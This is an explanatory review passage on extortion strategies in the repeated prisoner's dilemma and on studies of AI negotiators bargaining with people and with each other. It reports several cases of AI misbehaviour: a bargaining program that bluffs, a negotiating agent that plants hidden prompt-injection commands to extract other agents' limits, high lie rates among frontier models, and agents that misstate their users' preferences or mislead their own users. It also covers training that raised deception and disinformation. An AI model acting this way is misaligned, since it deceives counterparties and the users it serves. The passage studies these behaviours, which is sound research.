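People won 49.4% of rounds against the predictable computer in the first experiment and 47.4% in the second. The computer followed its pattern 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so a perfect opponent would have won about 80%. People therefore achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over chance. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 18 in the second did significantly better than chance in both blocks.

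### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Being unpredictable does not protect people against every strategy. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that force a fixed relationship between the players' average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy enforces

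own score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

where 1 is the score for mutual defection and χ is greater than 1. With χ set to 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the partner above that minimum.

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. The table shows one such strategy, with χ = 3. The change in the third column is [(extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)] / 26.

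| Last round | Payoffs to extortioner and partner | Change | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | +7/26 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column starts from 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated and 0 if not, then adds the change. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. They average zero only if the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the partner's. Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants.

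A partner who wants the highest possible score should always cooperate, which gives the partner 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. The extortioner needs to predict only that the partner will pursue their own score, not that they will make a particular mistake. Press and Dyson noted that a partner who understood the situation might refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of a better deal. This would be futile if the extortioner had set the strategy and was no longer adjusting it.

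### People who refused, and people who gave in

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. Both kinds rewarded cooperation, but the generous programs let the student score at least as much as the program did. A reanalysis of the data, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reports that each point was worth €0.10 and that the students were told only that they had an opponent.

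The extortionate programs earned significantly more than their human partners. But these programs averaged €0.19 and €0.21 per round, while the generous programs averaged about €0.24. People cooperated 34% of the time with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones.

If people had always cooperated, the stronger extortioner would have earned about €0.37 per round, nearly twice what it did earn, and its partners would have earned €0.19 instead of an average of about €0.13. A person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.01 per round and cost this extortioner about €0.03. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals to cooperate as punishment for unfair treatment, because people cooperated much more with the generous programs, which offered similar financial incentives to do so.

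In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that people might also need more time to learn, or might behave differently if they knew they were facing a computer. They had 256 students play against the stronger extortionate and generous programs from the earlier study, with 32 students in each combination of program, game length and whether they were told they were facing a computer.

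| Rounds | Did people know the opponent was a computer? | More successful program |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

In the long games where people knew they were playing a computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. People cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

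When people did not know they were playing a computer, 500 rounds made no such difference and cooperation with the extortioner fell over time, so time to learn was not enough. The researchers had told both groups that the opponent was fixed, but people may care less about fairness from a machine or see less point in punishing one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also found that the generous program did better in the conditions closest to the earlier experiment, which helps reconcile the two studies.

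Extortion can also persist between people when they are rewarded for outearning their partner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner.

Players cooperated 55% of the time without a bonus and 35% with one. Some bonus winners played in a way resembling extortion, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners defected in response. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than the generous players in the other pairs. The researchers identified both kinds of player partly by their results, so the study is better evidence that the bonus reduced cooperation than that people used the exact strategies Press and Dyson described.

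D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts only made cooperation break down.

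## Negotiation between language models and people

The extortionate programs in the prisoner's dilemma could use only their moves to pressure people. In a negotiation, a program can also use questions, excuses and false claims about what it values. Cicero did some of this in Diplomacy, but its results don't show how much its messages helped. Bargaining over a few items is easier to measure, because researchers can assign each side its own values for the items and add up the value of what each side gets.

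### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a program at Facebook to bargain in English over a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player sees only their own values for the items, which total 10 points. Players score the value of the items they get, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers first recorded 5,808 conversations between people hired online and trained a network to imitate them.

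The imitation compromised too easily, so they trained a copy of it to win points from a frozen copy. After each conversation, the training made each of the program's words more or less likely, depending on

credit for a word = 0.95^k × (final score − average score so far)

where k is the number of words between that word and the end of the conversation. If the program usually scored 6 and this time scored 8, a word ten places from the end would get a credit of about 1.2.

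Lewis and colleagues call this self-play, although only one copy was learning. When they let both copies learn, the language drifted from human English, the same problem with conventions that affects self-play in Diplomacy. So they kept the partner frozen and mixed in further training on the human conversations.

Some versions of the program could also plan. Before replying, they drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average score.

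The trained program with planning sometimes bluffed by asking for items that were worth nothing to it. In one conversation, only the two hats had any value for it, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four worthless books that it could later concede. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The program scored 10 and the person scored 6.

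Lewis and colleagues describe this as learned deception and report many cases, but they don't give a rate. A player who asks for nearly everything and then backs down would produce the same conversation. The program also only needed to learn that this kind of opening tended to end well in simulated conversations, not what its partner believed.

The scores show how much of the program's advantage transferred to bargaining with people, who thought the program was another person. The scores include conversations that ended without a deal.

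| Version | Its score against the imitation | Its score against people | People's score | Conversations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained for points | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Trained for points, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Training the program for points raised its score against the imitation model by 1.7 but lowered its score against people by 0.4. The version with both training and planning outscored people, 4.6 to 4.2, but scored no higher against them than the imitation model had. The main difference was that its human partners scored 1.6 points less. It got better terms when it reached a deal, but 43% of its conversations with people ended without one.

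The program tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitation, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing, much as students had refused to cooperate with an extortioner. The program also frustrated people when it opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counteroffer.

### Instructions in place of training

Recent experiments mostly use general-purpose language models, which can already hold a conversation. Researchers write a prompt that describes the model's role, its preferences and the rules, instead of training a negotiator on recorded bargaining. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

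In a competition run from MIT and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each resulting agent bargained with all the others over a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The first version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026).

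Agents with friendlier prompts reached more deals but got worse terms. Agents with more assertive prompts got better terms, but the two sides gained less in total.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever another agent then proposed less than it had revealed, this agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The question was designed for people, but the hidden commands work only on programs, so this agent, like the Go adversary, owed much of its success to a weakness that people don't share. It also ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its partners were.

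People also bargained with the agents. In the first version of the study, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, and their satisfaction ratings were moderately correlated (0.54) with those given by other agents. But that was only about six negotiations per agent, and the researchers estimated that they needed at least 100 to rank the agents reliably. These results therefore can't show whether the prompts that took the most from other agents also took the most from people.

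### Bargaining with people for money

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. One group of 26 bargained with each other, and two groups of 26 bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The researchers paid participants 40 yen for each point they earned in one randomly chosen round.

The first player makes an offer, which the second player can accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first player can accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. At each new stage, points lose 40% of their remaining value for the first player and 60% for the second.

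If both players cared only about money, we could find the equilibrium by working backwards. In the last stage, the first player would keep all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the counteroffer, because 60 × 0.6 is also 36. The second player would keep 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. The first player could therefore offer just 16 points at the start.

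Almost nobody made an offer that low. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. People offered an average of 41.7 points to each other and 38.2 to the model. The 130 offers in each group came from only 26 people, so they are weaker evidence than 130 independent offers would be.

People who moved first earned 56.3 points per round against the model and 51.4 against another person. Most of the extra five points seem to have come from the model's counteroffers. The model accepted about as many opening offers as people did, but when it refused one, its counteroffer gave the person 58 points on average, worth about 35 after the delay. When a person refused an offer from another person, both players usually ended up with nothing.

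In all 20 cases where the model refused an offer, its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused. People also refuse unfair offers at a loss to themselves, but the model's refusals punished the other player less. Participants who bargained with the model were somewhat more likely to say they had looked for the lowest offer it would accept, although the difference was only marginally significant.

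People who moved second earned 36.7 points against the model, slightly less than the 38.0 earned against other people. A rough calculation from the model's offers and people's replies suggests that it earned about 53 or 54 points when it moved first, a little less than people earned when they moved first against it. In this experiment, people were more likely than the model to have profited from the other side's habits.

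GPT-5.4 might have earned more by learning from earlier rounds. People became more willing to accept its unequal offers and accepted nearly all of them by the later rounds, but the model had no memory between rounds and kept offering 40.

People also accepted more of the model's offers when its earnings could affect another person's pay. In one of the two groups that faced GPT-5.4, each participant had an even chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against somebody else. This group accepted 97.6% of the model's opening offers below 50 points, compared with 86.0% in the other group. A company's AI negotiator might meet less resistance if customers think a person benefits from its earnings.

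Other experiments suggest that models may have some advantages. In an experiment by Chen and Huang, summarised by Fu and colleagues, people played retailers and language models played suppliers. Most outcomes were similar to those between people, but the models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers. Shen and Jin found that people changed their counteroffers less when they thought an algorithm had made the offer, because they assumed it was better informed. A program could exploit that assumption by making extreme offers, but the study used imagined scenarios.

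### Students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared models with more experienced negotiators, MBA students at the end of a negotiation course. In 89 completed sessions, students tried to sell a property to a model. In another 55, they negotiated a job offer with several terms, after coaching on that kind of negotiation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students.

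This is evidence that GPT-5 negotiates well, but not that it exploits weaknesses specific to people. A negotiator can do well by calculating the value of each term correctly and refusing bad deals.

The models also lied often. Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while models from xAI had rates in the single digits or low double digits. These rates don't show whether lying helped the models get better deals.

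### People and models at separate tables

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a specialised bargaining program in the same trading game. The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three, then repeated each game with groups made up entirely of copies of one language model or of the bargaining program, so people and models never played each other.

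Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades, and could gain by swapping chips they valued less for chips they valued more. The researchers paid people the increase in the value of their chips.

The specialised program was a Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for the other players' values and updates them as it observes their choices. If a player refuses four green chips for four blue ones, for example, the agent rules out every value below 50 cents for that player's blue chips. It then proposes the trade with the highest

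expected gain = its gain if the trade goes through × probability that someone accepts

The Bayesian groups achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o achieved similar shares, between 54% and 69%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%. Both language models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

People usually proposed to swap similar numbers of chips. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the model readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and other agents often refused.

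The scores add up the gains of all three players, so they measure how efficiently a group trades, not how much one player takes from another. They are not evidence that the Bayesian agent would exploit people, or that people would exploit the language models. The Bayesian agent also assumes that others will accept any trade that benefits them. Its copies do, but people may refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair.

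*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also compares people and models, in bargaining over a sale price. People usually settled near $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. Two small OpenAI models, whether buying or selling, tended to settle at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Some models acting as sellers revealed that minimum early on, despite instructions not to. A human buyer could benefit just by asking for the seller's lowest price.

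Vaccaro and Curhan report that some studies find strong similarities among negotiations between people, between AIs, and between people and AIs, while others find important differences. Results from negotiations between AIs therefore can't stand in for tests with people.

### Knowing what someone wants

To exploit someone, a negotiator has to do more than predict what they want. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested prediction and exploitation separately. One copy of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, sold a car to another copy. They negotiated ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side had private priorities.

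In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other wanted. The table shows the results from 100 trials of each kind. A score of 0 is no better than walking away, and 1 is the best possible deal for that side.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
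| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's score fell by 0.044, although that could be chance. Telling the buyer what the seller wanted barely helped the buyer.

Cosentino and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that, halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers had identified the other side's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy. The models then failed to use this information to get something in return.

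A seller who cares mostly about price and knows that the buyer wants a particular interior should offer that interior in exchange for a higher price. But in these negotiations, sellers who gave up their preferred interior or car model got almost the same price as sellers who did not. When the models made an offer that moved towards what the other side wanted, they usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities. The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did.

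The researchers then required the models to state before each offer what they would concede and what they wanted in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

A language model can describe the other side's priorities correctly and then write an offer that ignores them. The poker and Diplomacy programs avoid this problem because they calculate their moves directly from their predictions. An added planning component may help some language models. Zhu and colleagues tested one that tracks what each side wants and plans each turn. In job negotiations between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, it raised the share of the possible joint gain that the two sides achieved from 80% to 90%. GPT-5 reached 96% without the component and barely improved with it. These figures again measure the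 two sides' combined gain, not how much one gained at the other's expense.

A program can also use its information to benefit both sides. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people first negotiated for a bonus of up to $3 each. An AI system then talked to both of them about what they wanted and proposed a new deal, which they could accept or reject.

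### When the user is present

Many commercial agents will bargain on behalf of a user who can step in and give instructions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied how the user's involvement changes an agent's behaviour in 11,200 negotiations between language models, using eight models and seven games, including the books, hats and balls game from 2017. In some negotiations, the agent got its user's preferences in advance. In others, it had to ask the user, who also had to approve the final deal. Another language model played the user.

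An agent with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. It made more extreme opening offers in some games and conceded in smaller steps in most. The gain was about 36% in a game where players haggle over one price, but was not significant in the books, hats and balls game, where players also have to find trades that suit both sides.

Agents with a user present also became less honest. They presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. In one case, the user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable. Other misbehaviour towards the opposing party, such as giving false information about earlier offers or inventing rival buyers, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of negotiations, agents misled or unduly pressured their own users.

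The misbehaviour was almost uncorrelated with earnings. Much of it remained when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", although the extra earnings disappeared. A false statement by an agent is therefore poor evidence of exploitation by itself, because the agent may have misreported something without gaining from it.

These agents faced only other models, and the users were simulated. Much of the research on AI negotiators also has models bargain only with each other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, analysed 9,840 negotiations between models acting as buyers and sellers in a supply chain, 98.9% of which ended in agreement. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have with equally matched agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, from 2026, employees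 supplied the goods and said what they wanted, but Claude agents bargained on both sides. People can lose money in such markets without negotiating with a model themselves.

### Training on games and simulated audiences

The agents in these recent experiments were not specially trained to beat an opponent, but two lines of research from 2025 trained language models to win, one through games and the other through competition for an audience.

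In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by self-play on simple zero-sum games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised its scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests by just over 8%. They attribute the gain to habits useful in both settings, such as calculating expected values and considering cases one at a time.

This is transfer from a game to a different task, but not to exploiting people, since a mathematics problem has no opponent to deceive. Kuhn poker teaches bluffing, but the right amount of bluffing depends only on the payoffs. The researchers did not test whether the trained model bargained harder with people or lied to them more often.

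Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University came closer to that question in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would beat a competitor's. Other language models, each with a different character, played the customers, voters and readers, and the training favoured the messages they preferred.

| Setting | Gain with the simulated audience | Change in harmful content |
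|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou did not reward deception directly, so the models seem to have learned it because it appeared in winning messages or because it came with a more persuasive style.

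No human customers, voters or readers judged the messages in El and Zou's study, and no people played against the models in *SPIRAL*, so neither study can show that training to win makes a language model better at exploiting people. El and Zou's results show that such training can make a model more likely to mislead an audience, at least in simulations.

The 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues is still the closest test with people, because it compared the same program before and after training, against both an imitation of a human negotiator and real people. The large gain against the imitation disappeared with people, who refused demands that the imitation had accepted. El and Zou's simulated audiences may also be too easy to persuade, in which case their sales and votes would overstate what the models could achieve with real people. But real people would still receive the false claims, whether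 or not the claims persuaded them.
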